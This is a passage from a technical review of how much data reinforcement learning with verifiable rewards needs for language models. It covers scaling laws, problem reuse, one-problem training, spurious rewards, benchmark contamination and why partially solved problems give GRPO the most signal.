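| 14B | 0.074 | 0.074 | 5.0% |
| 32B | 0.099 | 0.106 | 6.7–7.1% |
| 72B | 0.116 | 0.132 | 7.8–8.7% |
| Limit for very large models | 0.135 | 0.163 | 8.9–10.7% |

The illustrative value of 0.1 is therefore about right for a 32B model. Instruct models had similar limits, of 0.133 and 0.148. A second family, Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B, followed the same formula with different constants, including a lower limit of about 0.09.

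Part of the rise in k comes from measuring progress by the logarithm of the error rate. A five-point gain in accuracy cuts the error rate by about 5% for a weak model that improves from 5% to 10%, but by 10% for a stronger one that improves from 50% to 55%. The 0.5B base model still got 93% of the held-out problems wrong after its training converged, so its k was bound to be small.

The evidence that k levels off is also weaker than the close fits (R² above 0.99) suggest, because only one Qwen model was larger than 32B and the formula assumes that a limit exists. The law has no formula for E(N), so it can predict how fast an untested model will improve but not how many problems it will solve.

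### The same practice with fewer problems

In the main runs, more problems also meant more training. Tan and colleagues fitted the same law with compute in place of data and found nearly the same slopes. Their appendix shows that the two slopes have to be equal if each problem uses a fixed amount of compute for a given model. The curves therefore can't show whether a model improved because it saw new problems or because it trained for longer. The problems also became harder as each run went on, which adds a third influence.

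A separate experiment held the total number of problem uses constant:

$$D_{\text{unique}} \times \tau = D_{\text{total}}$$

The reuse factor τ is the number of times each problem is used. With 50,000 total uses, τ = 1 means 50,000 different problems, τ = 25 means 2,000, and τ = 100 means 500. Each run used its own subset of problems with the same spread of difficulty, and every pass went through them from easy to difficult.

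The final error rate did not rise significantly for reuse factors up to 25, but at 100 the policy clearly overfitted. Up to a limit somewhere between those values, the total number of problem uses mattered much more than the number of unique problems. D in the law is therefore better understood as the total number of uses, including repeats.

The experiment doesn't show what causes the overfitting. Because the total was fixed, the most repeated set was also the smallest. A few hundred problems might cover too little mathematics even if the policy trained on each one only ten times.

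*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports an earlier limit for a 7B model trained for 20 passes over the MATH training problems. Success on the training problems and accuracy on MATH-500 both rose for the first five passes. After that, training success rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while MATH-500 accuracy stayed at about 72%.

This conflicts less with Tan and colleagues' result than it seems to. They compared repeated problems with an equal number of fresh ones. The 20-pass run had no such comparison, and accuracy might have reached a plateau with fresh problems too. On two other maths benchmarks, the later passes of that run barely changed single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) but greatly reduced pass@k at large k, so a policy can lose variety in its solutions before its single-attempt accuracy falls.

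The spacing between repeats seems to matter little. *Prompt replay* (2026) tested a method that reuses useful prompts during training and found no overfitting, even when a prompt could return every other step.

Sampling more rollouts per problem also improves results when problems are limited. With 7B models, Tan and colleagues found that 32 rollouts per problem gave the lowest error for a given number of problems. The best number of rollouts for a given compute budget increased with the budget.

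### Why pretraining tolerates fewer repeats

In pretraining, repetition becomes harmful much sooner. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites a widely used rule that the benefit shrinks after about four passes, and notes that the developers of the OLMo 3 models limited repetition to four to seven passes. The rule is not universal, since as many as 12 passes over synthetic text have produced gains.

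Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the cost directly. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes over the same text. The simplest version of their law is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\big(U(1+R)\big)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

L is now the error in predicting the next token, N the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens, and R the number of passes after the first. The other letters are fitted constants. The first three terms treat repeated text as new. The last term is a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its data. For the same total number of tokens, going from four passes to eight raises R from 3 to 7 and halves U, so the penalty becomes 4.7 times as large.

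In an earlier law from 2023, the value of each repeat decayed towards zero but never became negative. The law therefore couldn't describe harm from repetition, and it predicted too low a loss for heavily repeated text. In the most detailed version of the new law, the penalty grows faster than linearly with R, so each pass does more damage than the last.

The new law changes how to allocate compute when text is scarce. In one test with 500 million unique tokens, the older law predicted the best result from seven passes with a model of 950 million parameters, while the new law predicted it from three passes with a model of 2.2 billion. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one (lower is better).

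Reinforcement learning probably tolerates more repetition than pretraining because the policy generates new attempts on every pass. The effect of repetition is also limited to some extent, because a problem that the policy always solves no longer affects GRPO's updates. Pretraining, by contrast, keeps pushing the model towards the exact wording of a text it has already learned. The policy can still memorise an answer or a method that works only for one problem, which would explain why training success eventually rises without any gain on new problems.

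However, the limits of four and 25 passes are not directly comparable, because the first comes from the loss on individual tokens and the second from the accuracy of final answers. Training settings matter too. Lovelace and colleagues reduced their penalty by about 70% with much stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small.

### Whether accuracy reaches a ceiling

Under Tan and colleagues' law, errors fall towards zero as training continues. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, instead fitted a curve that levels off:

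$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R_C is the pass rate on held-out problems after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

Their longest run trained an 8B model for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours on about 52,000 maths problems. If each batch held 2,048 rollouts, 16 for each problem, the policy trained on each problem about 18 times on average. A curve fitted to the first half of the run gave a ceiling of 0.645 and closely predicted the second half. According to the fitted curve, the policy had made 80% of its total gain after 25,000 GPU-hours, 93% after 50,000 and 98% after 100,000.

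For comparison, Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, R_C = A − F/C^B, where F is another constant. Tan and colleagues' law is the special case with A = 1. The table shows the ceilings each type of curve predicted from part of the run. The pass rate actually levelled off near 0.65.

| GPU-hours used for the fit | Ceiling from the power law | Ceiling from the saturating curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500–50,000 | 1.00 | 0.645 |
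| 5,000–50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

With the wider range, the power law gave an incorrect ceiling of 100%, the same value that Tan and colleagues' formula assumes. A good fit over part of a run is therefore weak evidence of where accuracy will end up.

The two studies also cover largely different stages of training. Tan and colleagues' data curves end at about 50,000 problems. Khatri and colleagues fit their curve to many passes over a set of similar size, but leave out roughly the first pass because accuracy rises quickly and almost linearly during it. The power law may well describe the early rise in accuracy, and the saturating curve its later approach to a ceiling.

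Tan and colleagues' own results are compatible with a ceiling as well. Their appendix fits the same runs with a different formula:

$$L = L_{\text{floor}}(N) + \frac{S(N)}{1 + (D/D_0)^{\beta}}$$

L_floor(N) is the error rate that would remain no matter how much of this training the model received, and it is lower for larger models. S(N) is the share of errors that training can remove, and D₀ is the amount of data that removes half of that share. For models from 3B to 72B, D₀ was between about 3,600 and 5,900 problems. When fitted to the first 30% of each run, this curve predicted the rest about as well as the power law did. However, the power law implies that each doubling of the data brings the same proportional gain, while this curve implies that doubling brings almost no gain once D is far above D₀.

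Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the saturating curve against a log-linear law, in which accuracy rises by the same number of points with each doubling of compute. Over a short range this is almost the same as a power law with a small k, since

$$L_0\left(\frac{D}{D_1}\right)^{-k} \approx L_0\left(1 - k \ln \frac{D}{D_1}\right)$$

where L₀ is the error rate at some starting amount of data D₁. With k = 0.1 and ten times as much data, the left side gives 79% of the original error rate and the right side 77%.

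They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14B model, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the model trained on both maths and code levelled off, and the saturating curve predicted its average score better. Forecasts for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for maths.

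Cheng and colleagues also derived both laws from a simplified model in which training shifts the policy towards strategies that work. Both laws approximate the same process over a limited range. Each stays within 1% of the exact curve as long as the probability of choosing a working strategy rises by no more than 30 percentage points, so a short run can't distinguish between them. The difficulty also arises outside language models, in the game environment Craftax, where *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best results for a given compute budget did not follow one log-linear law throughout training.

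### A plateau does not mean the problems have run out

Khatri and colleagues kept the set of maths problems fixed, so their curves show the effect of more passes over the same problems rather than the effect of adding problems. Changes to other parts of the training still changed the accuracy at which the curves levelled off.

| Training set-up | Fitted ceiling (A) |
|---|---|
| Standard 8B run | 0.610 |
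| Maximum response length raised from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 |
| 2,048 rollouts per batch instead of 768 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 |
| Maths and code together (maths score) | 0.595 |

Repeating the standard run changed the ceiling by at most 0.015, so the first three changes had a real effect, but the last may not have. With the total number of rollouts fixed, using anywhere from 8 to 32 per problem made little difference.

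In an earlier comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. At the lower precision, a developer could easily have concluded that further training on the same problems wouldn't help and looked for new ones. Dropping problems that the policy had already mastered also raised the ceiling, a gain that came from selecting problems rather than adding them.

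All these ceilings apply to held-out problems from the same collection. In some runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising. A curve fitted to held-out problems can therefore overestimate improvement on the tests developers care about.

### What maths problems do for other tasks

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the gains carried over to other tasks. Accuracy rose on maths benchmarks not used in training, from the school-level GSM8K to AIME 2024, most consistently for the larger models. It hardly changed on HumanEval's programming problems or on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues, some larger models got worse, most clearly the 14B ones. The SuperGPQA and puzzle tests had only 200 questions each, so small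 changes would have been hard to detect.

How training on one kind of problem affects performance on others depends on the starting model and the test, as well as on the training problems. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems, and their scores on many tests outside maths moved in opposite directions. The Qwen model improved on a planning task called BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

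Their explanation is that training changes which strategies the policy prefers. Across 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 3.2 distinct approaches per question before training and 2.7 after. Accuracy on a task outside the training set rises if the task needs a favoured approach and falls if it needs one that training has suppressed. On this account, adding more problems of the same type would strengthen the same preferences, so it would not repair the loss on zebra puzzles.

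Adding a few problems from the weaker area seems more promising. In their second Qwen run, Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 maths problems and trained for the same number of steps. Coding scores improved, although the run did not do better everywhere. In Khatri and colleagues' joint run on maths and code, performance in both followed smooth curves, and the maths ceiling was close to that of the maths-only run.

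*Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), a report from Motif Technologies, gives another reason to train on a range of tasks. Training on instruction following alone made the model worse at maths and code, so the team put all three in every batch.

Instead of mixing several areas, a model can be trained on them one after another. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes this approach, and later stages rarely lowered the scores from earlier ones. In previous work by the same team, training on maths alone even raised code scores, unlike in Tan and colleagues' runs. The Nemotron models had already gone through extensive supervised training on maths and code, which may have helped gains in one carry over to the other.

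A developer who wants a generally capable model will therefore probably gain less from another 10,000 maths problems than from a smaller number of problems in an area the training set lacks. The evidence is limited, since none of these studies systematically varied the number of areas and the number of problems in each.

### Coding and computer-use agents

Newer studies have varied the number of tasks for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. In a typical task, the model edits a real code repository, and hidden tests check the result.

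In these studies, more tasks helped even with the same training settings. *CodeMidas* (2026) compares coding agents trained on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,545 tasks over the same range of steps, and scores rose with the number of tasks. Training on about 8,000 tasks from before quality filtering gave lower scores than training on the 5,545 that passed it.

*CUA-Gym* (2026) found the same pattern for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It compared training sets of 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks for a 35B model, and the larger sets gave higher scores throughout training. With 12,000 tasks, the score showed no sign of levelling off.

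This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that repeating a few thousand problems works as well as using many more. One possible reason is that maths problems in one collection share many techniques, whereas each repository or application has its own files, tools and conventions, so practice on one may help less with the next. The agents may also have gone through their smallest sets too many times. Both explanations are guesses, and the CUA-Gym comparison had only one run for each size. Still, at least for agents, it would be risky to assume that 25 repeats can replace new tasks.

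### How many problems developers use

Training set sizes in the table below vary by a factor of several hundred. The smallest is the set of expert-written coding tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026). The largest is the collection that Alibaba's Qwen team built for mid-training and reinforcement learning, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) used an open set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit. *Rufus-Air* (2026) is an open recipe for training a model after pretraining. Pass counts are calculated from steps and batch sizes.

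| Source | Type of problem | Unique problems | Passes, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Maths | About 52,000 | About 18 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Maths | 48,000 | 2.1, later extended to 3.7 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Maths and code | 53,000 | 1.9, later extended to 3.4 |
| *Soft-SVeRL* | Instruction following | 56,339 | – |
| *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* | Instruction following | 10,000 before filtering | – |
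| *CUA-Gym* | Computer use | Up to 12,000 | – |
| *CodeMidas* | Coding agent | Up to 5,545 | – |
| *Rufus-Air* | Coding agent | About 4,000 | – |
| *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* | Coding agent | 1,700 | – |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Software engineering | About 800,000 available | – |

The runs with a known number of passes all made fewer than 25, and Tulu 3's experiments made about 13, so these runs stayed within the range that Tan and colleagues found safe.

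The smaller agent sets do not always reflect a shortage of tasks, because the computation needed to run the tasks can limit training first. The Rufus-Air team left about 10,000 more software tasks unused. To score one attempt, it had to start an isolated computer environment, let the model make tens or hundreds of tool calls, and then run a suite of tests.

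## Training on one problem or a few

The smallest training set in that comparison still had 1,700 tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a single maths problem to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining on mathematics. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on the full set of 1,209 problems that the single problem came from. Its average over six maths benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% after training on the full set and 36.6% after training on two problems.

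One problem contains almost no mathematics that is new to a pretrained model, so most of the gain must come from abilities the model already had. Later researchers have mainly tried to identify those abilities and to determine how much of the gain reflects an improvement in mathematical ability.

### A problem the model could nearly solve

The 73.6% came from training on a geometry problem about a circle and a line, which the model solved in 22% of attempts before this training. Training on another problem, which Wang and colleagues studied more closely, gave 72.8% on MATH-500 and an average of 35.0%.

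In this problem, the wind pressure P on a sail varies with the sail's area A and the cube of the wind speed V. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The task is to find the speed that gives 32 pounds on 4 square feet:

$$P = kAV^3, \qquad k = \frac{4}{2 \cdot 8^3} = \frac{1}{256}, \qquad V = \sqrt[3]{\frac{32 \cdot 256}{4}} = \sqrt[3]{2048} \approx 12.70$$

The answer key gives 12.8, but the correct answer is 12.7. In 128 attempts, the untrained model answered 12.7 or 12.70 58% of the time and 12.8 6% of the time, so most of the model's good answers would be marked wrong. Correcting the key made little difference. The best MATH-500 score during training was 73.4% with 12.7 as the answer and 74.8% with 12.8.

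To find candidate problems, the team first trained on all 1,209 and ranked them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied over the run. The experiment therefore still required collecting a full set. But the ranking mattered little. Of the 14 problems that the team trained on individually, 12, including some from the bottom of the ranking, each raised MATH-500 accuracy by 28 to 38 points. A problem with a badly wrong answer key added 18 points, and one that the model almost never solved added 9.

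Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and 8 rollouts per copy, or 1,024 rollouts. Over 2,000 steps, training used the problem 256,000 times, and the policy attempted it about two million times. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, saw overfitting somewhere between 25 and 100 uses. Training on one problem doesn't save computation, and Wang and colleagues note that it may need more.

### Improvement after the problem is solved

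The policy's accuracy on its training problem approached 100% before step 100, but its test scores kept rising. Training on the sail problem raised the six-benchmark average by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, and training on the circle problem raised it by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

In GRPO, a group of rollouts that are all correct gives no signal, but training continued because the policy still made occasional mistakes. At 99% accuracy, a group of eight has a 7.7% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) of containing at least one error, so about ten of the 128 groups in each step still give a signal. If one rollout in a group is wrong, it gets a large advantage of −2.65, while each correct one gets +0.38.

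An entropy term in the loss helped the policy keep making those mistakes. It rewards the policy for spreading probability over more next tokens, which makes its attempts more varied. Without this term, the policy improved little after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling at a higher temperature added another 0.8. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the entropy term makes the policy try new approaches, while training on the problem penalises any that lead to a wrong answer.

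The policy began to overfit after about 1,400 steps of training on the sail problem and 1,800 on the circle problem. It then mixed the correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages when answering the training problem. But its responses to test problems stayed normal, and it still scored 74.0% on MATH-500 at step 1,860.

### How much of the gain is answer format

The MATH-500 scoring program looks for a final answer inside a LaTeX box. The untrained model produced a box in only 60% of its responses, and about 40% of its responses ended in repeated text. Teaching the model to box its answers would not be enough to correct this, because many responses apparently never reached an answer. When a second language model looked for the right answer anywhere in each response, it found one in 35.8% of them, almost exactly the official score.

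To measure the effect of format, Wang and colleagues rewarded every response from which the verifier could extract an answer, whether or not the answer was correct. The table compares this with their other controls.

| What Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B received | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Sail problem and a solution in the prompt, no training | 59.0 | 25.5 |
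| Entropy term alone, 20 steps | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| Format reward, 1,209 problems | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| Format reward, sail problem | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Correctness reward, only the step "calculate ∛2048" | 65.4 | 30.0 |
| Correctness reward, sail problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Correctness reward, 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 35.9 |

With the sail problem, the format reward alone produced 80% of the gain on MATH-500 and two thirds of the average gain. The shares were similar for the full set, so most of this model's gain from ordinary RLVR also came from format correction. The timing is consistent with this explanation. By step 60 of the sail run, 97% of responses contained a box and accuracy had reached 69.8%. The next 1,800 steps added only about four points.

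Rewarding correct answers to the sail problem still raised the MATH-500 score by 7.4 points more than rewarding format did, and the average score by 5.8 points more. Reducing the problem to its final cube root removed most of this extra gain. A problem with several steps seems to give training more useful reasoning to reinforce than a bare calculation does.

### What the entropy and label controls show

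The entropy term alone raised MATH-500 accuracy by 27.4 points, although no response earned any reward. Further training with this term made the output random, and accuracy fell to zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early gain also came from format correction, since the scores resemble those from the format reward. This could happen because less confident predictions help the model stop repeating itself. The gain is therefore poor evidence that exploration improves mathematical reasoning, although exploration did help when combined with a correctness reward.

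Training with only the reward-driven part of the loss was enough to produce most of the gain. It reached 71.8% on MATH-500, compared with 39.0% for training with weight decay and the KL penalty but without the reward-driven part. This is evidence against grokking as the explanation, because in grokking a network first memorises its training data and generalises much later, largely because of regularisation such as weight decay.

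The correctness of the answer key also mattered. When the key was 4, a wrong answer that the policy could learn to give, the best score was 57.0%. When it was a large number that the policy never produced, the policy received no reward and the best score was 64.4%, about the same as with the entropy term alone. Learning a wrong answer was therefore worse than receiving no reward, though the best score was still 21 points above the starting score.

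The rest of the gain looks like sharpening, which means that training makes the model more likely to produce good solutions that were already within its ability. A policy trained on one precalculus problem scored 82.3% on the number theory questions in MATH-500, while one trained on a number theory problem scored 66.1%, which suggests that the gain didn't come from learning the problem's topic. Without training, putting the sail problem and a solution written by the model itself into the prompt raised the average of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 22.4% to 37.4%, close to the 40.2% it reached after training on the problem.

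### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large set of maths problems with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. Before training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4%.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 26.0 |
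| Only answers matching a wrong label | 24.1 |
| A coin toss for each response | 21.4 |
| Any response with a boxed answer | 13.8 |

A large gain on this model is therefore weak evidence that the training problem, or even the reward, was useful. Low baselines also make the gains look larger. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including this one and the one-problem paper, with official or standardised evaluations, and found most of them too low. In their LessWrong post on incorrect baseline evaluations, they put the untrained 7B model at about 64% on MATH-500. Measured from that score, the 79.2% it reached after training on the sail problem would be a gain of 15 points instead of 28. However, they had not re-evaluated the trained models, whose scores might also rise under a better evaluation.

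Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to "code reasoning", in which the model writes Python to solve a problem but never runs it. The untrained 7B model did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those answers were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training raised that 65% share above 90%, even with random rewards. This cannot be the whole explanation, because if the two accuracies had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added 8 points to overall accuracy, and a rise to 100% would have added only 11.5, about half the gain from random rewards.

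Random rewards should not push the policy in any particular direction on average, but the 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* argues that GRPO's clipping makes them favour tokens that are already likely. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and clipping stops an update from having any effect once that probability has changed by 20%. The lower limit is then 0.72, and the upper limit is 1.08, which a probability can never reach. Clipping can therefore block decreases but not increases, so the token tends to become more likely. Training can thus strengthen the model's existing habits, which happen to help in the case of Qwen2.5-Math.

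Others dispute how much clipping explains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty verifiers, cites an argument that the bias is too small to matter and that stronger models benefit from random rewards for other reasons, but leaves the question open. The effect may also depend on chance. When Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model with random rewards, GRPO improved it under one random seed and made it worse under another. Two algorithms that follow the true gradient more closely left its performance unchanged.

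### Whether the model had seen the tests

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) suspected that Qwen models had seen the benchmarks during pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the full question. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, the Qwen model completed none.

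Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. They conclude that contamination is the main reason spurious rewards work on MATH-500. The evidence that the model had memorised the benchmark is strong, but it is less certain that this explains why spurious rewards work. The new problems are also a different kind of task, long calculations with awkward decimals, and habits that help with competition problems may not help with them.

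Memorisation also cannot easily explain all of the one-problem result. On Minerva Math, a set of university science questions, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of truncated problems, but training on the sail problem raised its score from 11.0% to 27.9%. Much of this gain probably came from format correction, and a model can have memorised an answer even if it cannot complete the question. On AIME 2025, which was released after the model, the score rose only from 6.7% to 10.8%.

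### Other starting models

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other models. The table shows averages over the six maths benchmarks. The last column gives the gain from the sail problem as a share of the gain from all 1,209.

| Starting model | Untrained | 1 problem | 16 problems | 1,209 problems | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | – | 35.9 | 95% |
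| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | – | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | – | 38.2 | 58% |

Training on one problem came close to matching the full set only for the two maths-specialised base models, and training on sixteen came close for two of the others. The shares for Llama and the Instruct model mean little, because even the full set improved them by less than three points. All the scores are somewhat inflated, because the team chose each run's best checkpoint by its results on these same benchmarks.

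Shao and colleagues tried one-problem training on ten models. It worked consistently on the Qwen models but rarely on Llama or on OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. For similar reasons, *Prompt replay* warns against using Qwen2.5-Math as the only test of a new training method.

The contrast between model families is not absolute. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a Llama model benefited from spurious rewards on two types of logic puzzle, although it almost never reasoned in code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome for an OLMo model depended heavily on whether a maths instruction accompanied the strings, and the same was true of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The effect of spurious rewards seems to depend on whether the model already has a useful way of working that the prompt can bring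 out.

### When eight problems are enough

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared training on 8 problems with training on up to 2,048. They drew the problems at random from those that each model solved at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts.

The number of training problems hardly affected how well Qwen models trained on maths or science did on similar tests. With eight maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B came within 1% of its highest training reward after 302 steps, by which point it had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its own highest reward after 55 steps but had gained only 10.8 points, and it needed at least 512 problems to improve substantially. The number of problems also mattered for the Qwen models when the training tasks involved graphs, which are probably rare in their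 pretraining data.

Fast progress on the training problems was therefore a bad sign. The Llama models gave more diverse responses than Qwen, but their written steps often did not support their final answers, which suggests that they were memorising the answers. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reasoning faithfulness" for how well a model's steps support its answer, and found that its level before any reinforcement learning predicted which models would generalise.

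Fine-tuning the base Llama-3.2-3B model on worked reasoning made it generalise from few problems, while fine-tuning it on final solutions to the same prompts did not. Further pretraining on maths strengthened the effect. Eight problems were enough only after the model had learned to reason by training on much more text.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, they found little improvement after the training reward levelled off, at most 1.5 points on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Their training objective had no entropy term, which may explain the difference.

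### One designed problem for several sciences

In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a single problem that would improve a model in many subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 140 steps, with 2,048 rollouts of the same problem per step, and tested it on mathematics, sciences, engineering and other fields. Training on one prealgebra problem raised the average score from 6.4% to 29.2%. Training on the MATH dataset gave 19.5%, and training on a selected subset of about 1,400 problems gave 25.0%.

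They also had language models write problems that combine physics, chemistry and biology, and chose the one that required the widest range of mathematical skills. The solver has to work out how many photons of 400-nanometre light are needed to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. This involves counting the bonds from the base sequence, converting their energy per mole to energy per bond, and dividing the total by the energy of a photon. According to the paper, this problem improved the model more than any of the natural ones.

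Its answer key is also slightly wrong. Breaking the fragment's 30 bonds takes 9.96 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and two photons supply only 9.94 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the strict answer is three photons rather than the two given in the key. As with the sail problem, the imprecise key evidently did not prevent a large gain.

Much of the improvement is probably format correction again. Training on a geometry problem raised the biology score from 5.1% to 55.1% and lowered the maths score from 20.4% to 15.5%. The model probably knew many of the biology answers already and learned to state them in a form that the scoring program accepted, since a geometry problem cannot have taught it biology. Showing the untrained model the prealgebra problem in its prompt raised its average to 19.4%, about the same as training on MATH.

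### How few decisions reinforcement learning changes

If training on a few problems can be enough, the change it makes to the model may be small. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the change in a model trained on an ordinary set of about 17,000 problems. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The team had the untrained model write the solutions while the trained model ran alongside it, and used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed on the most likely next token.

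This happened at about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the untrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained one habitually did, raised its accuracy to 13.2% and recovered 35% of the gain. The later substitutions added 5.2 points. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their benefit, so the trained model had learned something about when to change course.

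The substitutions changed only 4% of tokens, but each one affected everything written after it. Solutions with the substitutions were almost twice as long as the untrained model's. The combination also kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The experiment was a diagnostic, and the combination doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach the same accuracy because it requires the trained model at every step.

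### Eliciting old abilities and learning new ones

These results fit a common view that RLVR elicits abilities, meaning that it makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained with RLVR are more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but that the same models before RLVR solve a wider range of problems when allowed many attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed models' outputs without reshaping their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

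The one-problem experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning needs very little data to bring out an ability the model already has from pretraining. They can't show how much data a new skill would take, because they measured skills the model already had. The closest they came to testing a new skill was training on a problem the model almost never solved. The model had almost no rewarded attempts to learn from, and the 9-point gain was probably due to the entropy term. Rahman and colleagues had the same difficulty with graph tasks, and had to leave out their smaller models because they never solved the tasks in 16 attempts.

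A stronger starting model also has less unused ability for training to bring out. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had already learned to finish its answers, and training on the sail problem improved it by only 1.5 points. The distilled DeepSeek model, which had learned from long reasoning traces, got worse after about 100 steps of training on one problem but kept improving for longer when trained on 4 or 16. Wang and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters and no coding tasks.

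Long agent tasks differ even more from these experiments. The agents in *CodeMidas* and *CUA-Gym* kept improving as their training sets grew to thousands of tasks.

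## Why problems the model sometimes solves teach the most

When Wang and colleagues trained a model on one maths problem at a time, the least useful of their 14 problems was the one the model almost never solved. Part of the reason is that GRPO needs both correct and incorrect rollouts on a problem, and it rarely gets both when the model almost always fails.

### How often a group contains both

On a problem with pass rate p, a rollout earns a reward r of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average reward is p. Since r² equals r, the variance is

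$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - \mathbb{E}[r]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9, and zero at 0 and 1.

A group of G independent rollouts is entirely correct with probability p^G and entirely wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. Either way it is a zero-variance group and gives no signal. The chance of a mixed group, which does give one, is therefore

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

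| Pass rate | Mixed groups with 8 rollouts | Mixed groups with 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% | 47% |

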